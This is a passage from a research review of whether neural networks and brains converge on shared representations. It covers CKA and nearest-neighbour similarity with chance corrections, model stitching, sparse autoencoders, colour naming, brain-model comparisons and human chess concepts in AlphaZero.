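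Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that chance affects CKA much more. The score expected by chance rises with the networks' width, the number of units in a layer. Depth also raises the reported score, because researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the highest chance score tends to be higher for the deeper networks. Since more capable models are usually wider and deeper, their scores would rise even if they had nothing more in common.

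To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times, each time repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold, τ, at the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded, and rescaled the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s was below τ. For example, a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

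Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between nearest-neighbour similarity and capability stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which pictures were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. Video models showed the same pattern. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

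### The trouble with taking the best layer

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argued in October that the correction itself could have removed the trend in CKA. They give the average CKA after shuffling n inputs as

√(d_A · d_B) / (n − 1),

where d_A and d_B are the effective numbers of dimensions over which the two representations spread. In the small example both are 1, so the chance level is 1/4. If two networks spread 1,024 pictures evenly over 512 dimensions, it is about 0.5. The chance level for nearest neighbours doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so it is the same for every layer.

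This matters because the highest real score and the highest chance score can come from different layers. Suppose a small model has a best CKA of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2, which gives a corrected score of 0.38. A larger model has a best CKA of 0.6, but the activations in one of its other layers spread over so many dimensions that the threshold rises to 0.45. Its corrected score is 0.27, but it would have been 0.5 with the small model's threshold.

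Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the correlation between a model's size and its best CKA with vision models.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where real scores grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers chose the middle or last layer in advance, the CKA trend had the same direction before and after correction in all four families. The disappearance that Gröger and colleagues reported therefore doesn't settle whether networks converge globally.

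It also doesn't show that they converge. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each in this test, and three sizes would be in perfect order by chance one time in six. For LLaMA-1, correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, a reversal Shi and colleagues had not expected.

A more basic problem is that both measures can be sensitive to a few extreme activations. Huh and colleagues trimmed these before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped the trimming for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in nearest neighbours from 0.84 to −0.92. Evidence that representations converge with capability shouldn't depend on this step, but at least in this model family it does.

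### Which things are close, and how close

Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. It counts the links shared by two networks' minimum spanning trees, where each tree connects all the pictures using the smallest total length of links. In the example, A and B share all four links, while A and C share three.

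More capable networks were also more similar by this measure, even after the correction for chance. You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared link if the networks disagreed about its length. When a 10% disagreement removed about 60% of the credit, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. The rise with capability also flattened out, which is more informative than the drop, since a harder test was bound to lower the scores. You and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things belong together, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

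The global half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always links each picture to its nearest neighbour and so contains a lot of local information. In A's tree, three of the four links join nearest neighbours, and only the link between the dog and the car joins separate groups. In real pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined nearest neighbours. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but without a clear trend in size.

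Shi and colleagues arrange all these tests in a lattice, a diagram that shows which tests are stricter than others. The strictest test requires two networks to agree on every distance. The next requires only that they rank all the distances in the same order. Agreement on neighbours and agreement on spanning trees are both weaker than this, and neither implies the other. Two networks can pass a weaker test and fail a stricter one, so some of the apparent contradictions between the 2026 papers come from running different tests on much the same models.

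Vision and language models differ in which pairs they place closer together. A more hopeful explanation for their low CKA scores would be that, as with the lattice, the distances are in the same order in both models and one model only stretches the long ones more. Shi and colleagues tested this by finding the best such stretch. It explained only about 0.1% more of the difference between the models' distances than a straight-line fit did.

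### Coarse and fine agreement

With only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other vehicle, because the collection contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the ten-neighbour score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Each model's neighbours were better matches in the larger collection, but the two models had different neighbours. A vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections.

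The score for pictures and text stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the pictures. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that at least part of the collapse occurs because keeping the number of neighbours fixed makes the comparison finer as the collection grows. That seems right, but the finer comparison is still informative, because in their tests networks that had more in common to begin with agreed at a finer level. As the collection grew, the scores fell quickly for a vision model paired with a language model, more slowly for two vision models, and hardly at all for language models that differed only in their random starting weights.

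Captions leave out a lot, which might explain the gap between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues tested this with longer and longer descriptions. Similarity between the two kinds of model rose until descriptions reached about 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the similarity between two vision models. Within a category, language models closely matched one another on which descriptions were most alike, and vision models closely matched one another on which pictures were. So each kind of model represents fine detail consistently, but the two kinds organise it differently.

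Models can disagree on which two cars are most alike without contradicting the modest form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which requires only that different minds have the concept of a car. This kind of disagreement matters more for a concept such as honesty, because a safety plan may depend on cases close to the boundary. A similarity score that mostly reflects the difference between cars and dogs is no evidence about whether models agree on those cases.

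Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. The rise in similarity partly continued when they measured capability with simple language tests, but it levelled off when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge.

### Untrained networks are alike too

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) studied 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 reasoning problems. It also compared randomly initialised, untrained versions of the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Nearest-neighbour similarity showed the same pattern, at 0.592 for untrained networks and 0.435 for trained ones.

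The likely reason is that even a random network preserves some of the structure of its input. If two problems share most of their words, almost any network of this type will represent them similarly. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the link between each representation and its input, which removes the effect of similar inputs along with any learned agreement. Shuffling therefore tests whether two networks agree more than they would by chance, but testing whether the agreement comes from training requires a comparison with untrained networks.

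Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less similar, contrary to the Platonic hypothesis, and this apparently happened in the models they studied. But the hypothesis is mainly about what happens as trained models become more capable, and similarity could fall early in training and rise again later. Their figures can't rule this out because they compare only the beginning and end of training. They also used CKA without correcting for chance. With 800 problems and representations of a thousand or more dimensions, chance alone could produce a substantial score.

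Usama and Chang also found that the models' representations were more alike on problems that most of the models got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), which counts against treating similarity as a sign of understanding. Mathematics was the exception, perhaps because there are only a few correct ways to do a calculation. On the other problems, models that fail may resemble one another because none has picked out what matters, and each represents the text only vaguely. Usama and Chang found some support for this explanation in the models' attention, which was more spread out on the harder problems.

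### Shared data and shared designs

The most serious difficulty for the natural abstraction hypothesis is that the networks are not fully independent. Nearly all the language models in these studies are transformers trained on overlapping collections of internet text, and the vision models were trained on photographs that people chose to take. Two networks may both have a concept of a wedding cake because people care about weddings.

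The co-occurrence argument doesn't help here, because it shows that ideal learners recover the statistics of their data but assumes that these match the statistics of reality. In holiday photographs, beaches appear with smiling people far more often than they do in reality. Two networks could converge perfectly on this pattern without learning anything an alien would need to know.

Some of the evidence suggests that similarities between models come from their training data. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models, which learn from pictures together with their captions, were the vision models most similar to language models. Further training on picture categories alone made them less similar to language models. Huh and colleagues also note that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and that everyone uses much the same hardware. Both could make AI systems resemble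 one another for reasons that have little to do with the world.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested world models, which learn to predict what will happen next in an environment when an agent acts, rather than learning from captions. The study used five simulated environments, including a maze, a rope and a pile of loose grains. Each world model had a fixed vision network, which turned images into numbers, and a predictor, which learned how those numbers change. The researchers varied the vision network and compared the predictors by their nearest neighbours.

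After one pass through the training data, the predictors were usually less alike than the vision networks. By the tenth pass they had often become more alike again, mainly those that used transformers for vision. In several environments they did so without returning to the arrangement in their own vision networks, which suggests that they didn't just inherit the similarity those networks already had. This is some of the best evidence that learning to predict the same world can make networks more alike, although longer training didn't make them steadily more so.

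The predictor that used a ResNet for vision remained different from the others. Li and colleagues attribute this to its architecture. If they are right, the difference counts against the claim that a wide variety of learners converge. But the ResNet version was also the worst at planning in four of the five environments, so it may have differed because it never learned the environment well.

This experiment only partly rules out shared data and design as the reason the networks agree. All the predictors had the same design and learned from the same simulations, and three of the vision networks were transformers that had learned from human photographs. A stronger test would vary the data and the design separately. One could train the same kind of network on photographs and on radar measurements of the same landscape, then train two very different kinds of network on the radar measurements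 alone. If only the networks with the same data or the same design agreed, the structure of the world would explain little of their agreement.

### Joining two networks together

A more practical test is whether one network can use another's representations. In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and train only a small connection between them. If the combined network works, the later layers can use what the early ones represent.

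Huh and colleagues review several successful attempts to connect separately trained models. Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places, and the result performed well. The early layers were easier to exchange than the later ones. Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, and the combination could answer questions about pictures. Moschella and colleagues joined the first half of a model trained in English to the second half of one trained in French, and they did not need to train the connection for the combination to work.

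Li and colleagues stitched their predictors together and had them plan routes. In the simple maze, two of the best world models each succeeded every time on their own, and a combination of the two succeeded 90% of the time. In a harder environment with a wall, they succeeded 90% and 86% of the time on their own, and the combination succeeded 62% of the time. A third model succeeded more than half of the time with the wall on its own, but when it supplied the early layers for either of the other two, the success rate was 2% or less.

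These failures are useful because nearest-neighbour scores wouldn't have predicted them so clearly. The successes are weaker evidence because Li and colleagues used small nonlinear connections, which can rearrange a representation as well as pass it on. Success with a linear map, or with no trained connection, is better evidence that both networks already had the information in a similar form.

### Do the same features recur?

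All these comparisons treat a representation as a whole, while the natural abstraction hypothesis is about separate concepts. Sparse autoencoders come closer to isolating concepts by rewriting each representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, so the representation of a red car on a road might become "red" plus "car" plus "road".

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that networks converge on which features apply to which things. In their model, a network represents an input x as

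f(x) = A(z ⊙ m) + noise.

The list z contains a 1 for each attribute of x and a 0 for every other attribute, and it is the same for all networks. Each network has its own dictionary A of directions and its own list m of how strongly it expresses each attribute. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Under some further assumptions, two inputs that share many attributes are neighbours in every good network, but their exact distance depends on m. This would explain why networks are more alike in which inputs are neighbours than in the distances between inputs.

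Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on many vision and language models. As their theory predicts, the sparse versions of the representations were often more similar across the two kinds of model than the originals were. The theory also predicts that noise should shrink with more data. For common English words, noise seemed to be roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the noise. If this holds more widely, networks' representations will be least similar for things that rarely appear in their data, which is a drawback for studying unfamiliar concepts.

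The result supports the idea of shared attributes, but because it compares how the networks arrange inputs after the rewriting, it doesn't establish that a particular feature in one dictionary has a counterpart in another. The evidence for such counterparts is better for some single neurons. Huh and colleagues describe work by Dravid and colleagues, who found "Rosetta neurons" that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models.

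Sparse autoencoders may not find the same features consistently even within one network, since different teams that mapped the same large language model found different features. A mismatch between the features found in two networks could therefore come from the autoencoders instead of the networks. The natural control is to train several autoencoders on one network with different random seeds and count how many features recur. That count is roughly the best match to expect between two different networks.

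Random starting weights can matter even in very simple networks. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct data without a sparsity requirement. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs at any sample size agreed on distances or neighbours closely enough to pass their tests. When training also penalized large weights, the pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples onwards. The data were enough to determine what information the networks kept, but whether they arranged it the same way depended on the training method.

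### From a similarity score to a shared concept

A high CKA score doesn't guarantee that two networks share any particular concept. If each network represents 100 unrelated features with equal strength, and they have 99 of them in common, their CKA is 0.99. The score is the same even if the feature one network lacks is an important one, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous.

A low score doesn't show that a concept is missing, either. Suppose two networks represent the same two unrelated features, the size of an object and its colour. In one network the values for size are ten times as large as those for colour, and in the other the reverse is true. Their CKA is about 0.02, although a linear probe could read both features from either network. Under the identifiability theorem of Roeder and colleagues, two models that make the same predictions can differ in this way, because their representations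 can be related by any invertible linear map.

Even information that two networks share may not affect what they do. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict from one model's activations whether it would answer a problem correctly, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time on those models, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the part of the representation that the probes relied on changed only 1.5% of the models' answers, or 5.5% in a test with more problems. The models also became much less alike as they approached an answer, with average CKA falling from 0.875 in the layers before the probes began to work to 0.274 afterwards.

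It would be better to test directly whether two networks share the concept of a dog. One could fit a linear map between the networks using only pictures without animals, then use it to transfer a probe for dogs from one network to the other. If the transferred probe detected unusual dogs but not wolves, and the same procedure failed with untrained networks, the two networks would share more than a rough arrangement of pictures. The result would be even more convincing if one network had never learned from anything people wrote or photographed.

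## Comparing models with people and animals

Brains didn't learn from the internet, so they make a more independent comparison than a second network does. Comparing networks with brains also helps show whether the concepts different systems share are the ones people have.

### Colour words

Colours vary smoothly, but every language has a limited number of words for them, and the boundaries between those words differ across languages. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) derives these boundaries from a trade-off between brevity and accuracy.

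In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says one word, and a listener tries to work out the colour. Because perception is imprecise, the speaker's meaning M spreads some probability over similar colours. If W is the word and Y is a colour drawn from the speaker's meaning, an efficient language minimises

I(M; W) − β I(W; Y).

The first term is the complexity of the vocabulary, measured as the number of bits a word carries about the speaker's meaning. I(W; Y) is the vocabulary's accuracy, and β is the weight given to each bit of accuracy.

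Suppose there are only four colours, two similar reds and two similar blues, and all are equally common. A speaker who has one of the reds in mind gives it a probability of 75% and the other red 25%, and likewise for the blues.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| "Red" and "blue" | 1 | 1 |
| A word for each colour | 2 | 1.19 |

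Using separate words for the two reds and the two blues adds one bit of complexity but only 0.19 bits of accuracy. If each colour always gets the same word, the two-word vocabulary is best when β is between 1 and about 5.3, and the four-word vocabulary is best above that.

Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the theory using a standard model of human colour vision and the names that speakers of American English and 110 languages from non-industrialised societies had given to 330 colour samples. For each language, they found the β that fitted best and compared the real vocabulary with the ideal one for that β. On languages held out of the fitting, the average shortfall from the ideal was 0.18, compared with 0.70 for an older theory that measured complexity by counting common colour words. The real and ideal vocabularies also had similar boundaries between colours. The difference between them was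 0.18 on a measure where 0 means identical, compared with 0.47 for the older theory.

This is an impressive result for a theory with one adjustable number per language. The theory also takes as inputs human colour vision and an estimate, based on other languages, of how often people need to express each colour. It therefore predicts colour words for creatures with our eyes and needs, and would presumably predict different ones for a bee. That makes it a good model for a theory of natural abstraction, which also has to account for the learner's limits.

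*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended the approach to animals and objects people make, and recovered parts of a previously proposed order in which languages acquire animal names. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained neural networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks' vocabularies had nearly the same balance between complexity and accuracy as human languages, which suggests that the efficiency doesn't depend on human biology.

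The resemblance depended on the networks communicating in discrete symbols. A network's internal representations don't have to fit into words, so the trade-off may be more useful for predicting how a superhuman system would communicate with others than for predicting which concepts it would use to think.

### Cohesive regions and unicorns

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a more geometric account of natural concepts. He represents things as points in a "conceptual space" whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, size and sweetness. A natural concept is a cohesive region of this space, usually a convex one, so anything between two members is also a member. For example, every shade between two shades of red is also red.

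Requiring concepts to be convex rules out Goodman's "grue", because grue forms two separate blocks, one green and one blue, in a space with dimensions for hue and date. But someone could choose other dimensions in which grue is convex, so the account depends on which space a mind uses. Human colour vision supplies a space for colours, but nobody knows what space a superhuman system would use for diseases or economies.

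Another objection is that cohesion doesn't separate natural kinds from fictional ones. Unicorns form a cohesive region near horses, since any animal between two unicorns would also be a unicorn, but no real animal falls in that region.

A theory based on shared information better explains the concept of a unicorn. Unicorns don't exist, but the many stories and pictures of them have a lot in common. Two networks trained on human culture will both learn the concept, and it will match the human one. A match between networks and people therefore doesn't show that a concept describes anything outside human culture.

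### Categories and typical members

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used a version of the trade-off between brevity and accuracy to analyze more than 40 language models. They used data from classic psychology experiments in which people had rated how typical 1,049 items were of their categories, 34 in all. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

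The researchers grouped each model's representations of the items into clusters and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models reached about 0.55 at their best layers. Model size made little difference, and BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

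The models did worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category's name, and compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT reached 0.38. The result shows that a model can group things much as people do and still arrange them differently within each group. The models may still contain the information about typicality, since they might represent it in some other way.

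Shani and colleagues also found that the models' clusters balanced compression and preserving meaning better than human categories did. They concluded that people give up efficiency for flexibility. I find this unconvincing. Their measure gives better scores to clusters that are compact in the model's own space, and the clustering program searches that space for compact clusters, so human categories were almost certain to score worse. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured efficiency in a space based on human vision and found that human colour words were close to ideal.

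### What networks share with brains

To compare a network with a brain, researchers show both the same pictures and use linear regression to predict the activity of one from the other. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, did this for more than 200,000 dimensions of vision networks, where a dimension is a direction along which a network's activations vary. They measured how well they could predict each dimension from other networks and, separately, from brain scans of eight people who had all looked at the same 872 photographs.

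Most dimensions were found in only one network, and the brain scans couldn't predict them. A few were common to nearly all the networks, and these were also the most brain-like. The correlation between how widely a dimension was shared and how brain-like it was came to 0.61 for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 0.65 for networks with different architectures and 0.68 for networks trained on different tasks. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its five or ten most widely shared dimensions, its overall similarity to the brain hardly changed.

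Some dimensions are easy to predict from anything because they account for so much of a network's activity. Controlling for this lowered the correlations to between 0.29 and 0.40, so it explains only part of the pattern. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but these were much less brain-like and captured simple features such as brightness gradients. The shared dimensions in the late layers of trained networks grouped pictures by subject, such as food, sports or animals.

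Hosseini and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by varying the stimuli. They selected sentences and pictures that different networks represented similarly, and found that the networks matched brain activity better on these than on ones that the networks represented differently.

A LessWrong post about Chen and Bonner's paper, *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, called it some of the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The paper is good evidence that the structure networks share is also found in human brains. But nearly all the networks learned from photographs that people took. Chen and Bonner also found shared, brain-like dimensions in networks trained on very different pictures, such as faces and places, though they describe that analysis as preliminary.

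In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied what the shared dimensions represent. They broke down each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions and asked people whether the pictures that scored highest on a dimension had anything in common. Of the least shared dimensions, 78% made no sense to people, compared with 4% of the most shared. About 80% of the most shared dimensions involved a recognisable kind of object or idea.

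Models with more widely shared dimensions were better at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys (a correlation of 0.74) and which of three objects people would call the odd one out (0.76). The effect on individual predictions was modest. Odd-one-out predictions based on the more widely shared half of a model's dimensions matched people's choices 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

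A model's size and accuracy were unrelated to how much it had in common with the others. This fits poorly with the idea that networks converge as they become more capable. Mahner and colleagues point out that their collection favours models suited to tasks people find useful, so the shared dimensions may partly reflect what people want from vision models.

### Do better models become less like brains?

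For a superhuman system, the most important question is whether models become more or less like humans as they become more capable. For years, vision networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting activity in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a part of the primate brain that responds to objects. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) found that this trend had reversed.

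The researchers used recordings from the IT cortex of two monkeys. Each monkey had looked at many points in 14 pictures, which produced a map of the parts of each picture that excited its neurons. The researchers then tried to predict these maps from the best layer of each of 135 networks. Beyond a certain accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, the best predictions got worse. One network with an accuracy of 84.9% predicted the maps no better than another with 74.3%. The most accurate networks often responded to the background, while the neurons responded to faces, objects and things associated with faces.

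Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, reported the same reversal on three benchmarks. On Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for models of the brain, networks predicted IT activity better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, at which point they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Networks with higher accuracy predicted IT activity less well. In a separate comparison of several hundred networks, 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of those four, released in 2023, predicted IT activity no better than a small network from 2019.

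For the third benchmark, people playing an online game marked the parts of a picture that matter for recognising an object, and the researchers compared these with the parts that most affected each network's answer. Agreement peaked at about 50% of the variation and then dropped sharply as the networks became more accurate. Some accurate networks relied on background textures, or even on watermarks.

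The size of the decline is uncertain. Linsley and colleagues drew their trend lines through the networks on the Pareto frontier, those that no other network beats on both accuracy and brain prediction. Such a frontier always slopes downwards, because a network is excluded if a more accurate one predicts the brain at least as well. The slope alone is therefore weak evidence. Newer networks also haven't matched the old peak, which is stronger evidence, but the network at the peak on Brain-Score was designed to predict the visual cortex. The monkey recordings covered just 28 pictures and came from areas chosen because they respond to faces.

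### Larger studies of scale

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves, so that they could vary size and data separately. They fitted these curves for the match with primate brains and behaviour:

brain match = 0.48 − 0.55 C^−0.16

behaviour match = 1 − 1.4 C^−0.06

Here C is the computation used in training, in units of 10^13 operations, and 1 is the best possible score. The behavioural test measured whether networks confused the same objects as primates did. The curves give these values:

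| Operations in training | Brain match | Behaviour match |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10^21 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 10^23 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The brain match levels off while the behaviour match keeps rising, although Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested. If they do hold, a network could make nearly the same mistakes as a primate while its internal activity reached only about half the maximum possible similarity to the primate's. Behavioural tests would then mislead us about how human its concepts were.

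In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of DINOv3, a network that learns from pictures without labels, and found that larger versions predicted human brain scans slightly but consistently better. The average correlation rose from 0.096 for a network with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. The gain was largest in brain areas far from the early visual cortex, and those areas also took the most training to match.

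These results can be reconciled, because Gokce and Schrimpf changed the scale while keeping the training methods fairly constant, whereas Linsley and colleagues compared published networks that differed in many ways. Scale alone seems to bring small gains or none, so any real decline probably comes from something else about the newer networks.

The choice of layer can create a false decline with model size. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that large vision models often look worse than small ones when researchers use only the final layer, but that larger models do better when researchers use intermediate layers. Linsley and colleagues had already used each network's best layer, so the choice of layer doesn't explain their result.

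Whether larger language models predict brain activity better than smaller ones depends on the study's controls. According to the review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), some studies found that they do. In another study, which compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or reversed.

A good prediction score can also hide differences. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that the best vision models could predict a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain could, so the test no longer distinguishes between good models. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), trained and untrained networks sometimes had similar scores but captured different parts of the brain's response.

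### Can training explain the drop?

In the 2023 study, the drop appeared in transformers and in networks that were trained on more data, learned without labels, or were trained to resist misleading noise. Linsley, Feng and Serre later analysed the networks statistically. Among the less accurate networks, those with more training data and higher accuracy predicted brain activity better. Among the more accurate ones, none of the design choices they examined, including size, architecture and the variety of the training data, explained the differences in how well the networks predicted brain activity.

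The match did improve when Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to recognise objects while also relying on the parts of a picture that people had marked as important. These networks predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than any of the others, without losing accuracy. So a network can be highly accurate and have brain-like features, but ordinary training doesn't seem to favour those features.

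Other studies found that a network's training affects how closely it matches the brain. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) confirmed that training a network to resist misleading noise makes it match two early visual areas better. Raugel and colleagues trained identical networks on everyday photographs, satellite images or pictures of cells, and the networks trained on everyday photographs were the most brain-like.

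I suspect the test explains much of the drop. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a network can gain its last few points of accuracy by learning distinctions that monkeys have no use for, or by exploiting quirks of internet photographs. A network that only labels photographs also lacks the general abilities that Wentworth's version of the hypothesis requires. But the result still counts against the assumption that a more accurate system will have more humanlike concepts.

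### Other animals

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) argues that minds share concepts only where they share senses, bodies, needs and surroundings. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. On this view, a bee with a bigger brain and more data would still not acquire human representations.

Animals do share some features. People, mice and many artificial networks all have units that detect edges at particular angles, which is an efficient way to encode natural scenes. Light-sensitive cells evolved independently several times. A bat's echoes, a mouse's whiskers and a person's eyes provide very different information, but all can reveal a solid obstacle.

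Animals also differ greatly in what they sense. Bees see ultraviolet but not red. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, compared with three in people. Bogong moths have neurons that work as a star compass, and migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. Bosch and colleagues stress that these differences are useful to the animals. If every mind were moving towards a single ideal set of representations, these differences would probably look more like errors.

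This is a strong argument against the idea that all minds converge on everything, but a weaker one against the natural abstraction hypothesis, because most of the examples are about senses, which matter less to minds that can build instruments. Nobody has tested the prediction about the bee, and a bee with the right instruments might well discover red.

Chen and Bonner suggest recording how several species respond to the same objects and checking whether the same dimensions appear in all of them. This would provide much better evidence, and they note that little is known about which dimensions mammals share and which are specific to one species. The match between vision networks and monkeys is encouraging, but monkeys are closely related to us and have very similar eyes.

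### Human likeness in a mind unlike ours

A superhuman system could have every human concept and many others. Its overall similarity to a human brain might then be low, even though people could find all their concepts inside it. A system that had replaced human concepts with alien ones could score equally low, but it would be much harder to align.

Predicting in both directions would help to distinguish a system that kept human concepts from an alien one. If a linear map can predict human brain activity from the system's activity, the system still contains the information in that brain activity in an accessible form. If brain activity can't predict most of the system's activity, the system also represents things that the brain doesn't, or at least that the scanner can't detect. Both systems would do badly on the second test, but only the one that kept human concepts would do well on the first.

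Linsley and colleagues predicted neurons' responses from networks, so the decline they reported is the more worrying kind. Adding new concepts to a network shouldn't by itself make the old information harder to find, provided there are enough data to fit the map from networks to neurons. They used only 28 pictures, which may have been too few.

Training a system on human judgements complicates the test. Mahner and colleagues studied nine vision models that other researchers had trained this way, and found that most became better at predicting both the responses of monkey neurons and human choices. Such training may be useful for safety, but the improvement is weak evidence about which concepts are natural, because people supplied the answer. The training could also make a system look human on the kinds of example people had judged without changing how it handles others.

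Comparing a model's concepts with human ones can't identify a concept that people lack, but it can narrow the search. Most of the dimensions that people couldn't interpret in Mahner and colleagues' study appeared in only one model, and many of these may be noise. People also couldn't interpret 4% of the widely shared dimensions, which are more interesting because many networks learned them independently. Researchers could test whether these dimensions help to predict something new about the objects in the pictures, such as their weight or what they are made of. If they do, the networks may have learned a real pattern that people have no name for.

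## Systems that already exceed people in one domain

A pattern that people can't name might be a useful concept or just noise. It is easier to tell which in a field where a system clearly outperforms people, because its concepts help it win games or prove theorems. Researchers can also use such systems to test whether people can learn a concept they never had and whether any theory predicted it, which earlier comparisons couldn't show.

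### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It never saw a human game, so any human concepts inside it can't have come from human data. Its neural network takes a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then uses the network to explore the most promising lines of play.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes to find human chess concepts in the network. They took some concepts, such as king safety, from the formulas of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 more themselves. The probes recovered many of the concepts, and did much better on the trained network than on the raw board or an untrained network. They often did badly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps,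 then improved quickly.

The researchers also tried to use the difference in the number of each kind of piece to reproduce the network's estimates of who would win. The weights that worked best were close to the values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games from different stages of training before seeing the other results. He concluded that AlphaZero first learned what pieces are worth and later learned how to keep the king safe, which matched the measurements.

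This is good evidence that very different learners can arrive at the same concepts. People invented chess, but the queen's value follows from the rules, and AlphaZero found it without help. Anyone could have guessed that a strong player would keep track of material, but nobody seems to have derived this from a theory of abstraction beforehand.

As AlphaZero improved late in training, the probes became less accurate at predicting Stockfish's scores for threats and material. Stockfish's formulas for these human concepts are fairly crude, so AlphaZero may have developed better versions of them. The probes could already detect most human concepts halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues couldn't explain most of the patterns they found in its later layers, so those layers were a good place to look for concepts that people lack.

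The game didn't determine everything that AlphaZero learned. In the Ruy Lopez opening, experts consider two replies about equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the second reply a much higher probability. A theory of natural abstraction should be able to predict that a choice like this is arbitrary, but it needn't predict the choice itself.

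### Extracting a concept that nobody has labelled

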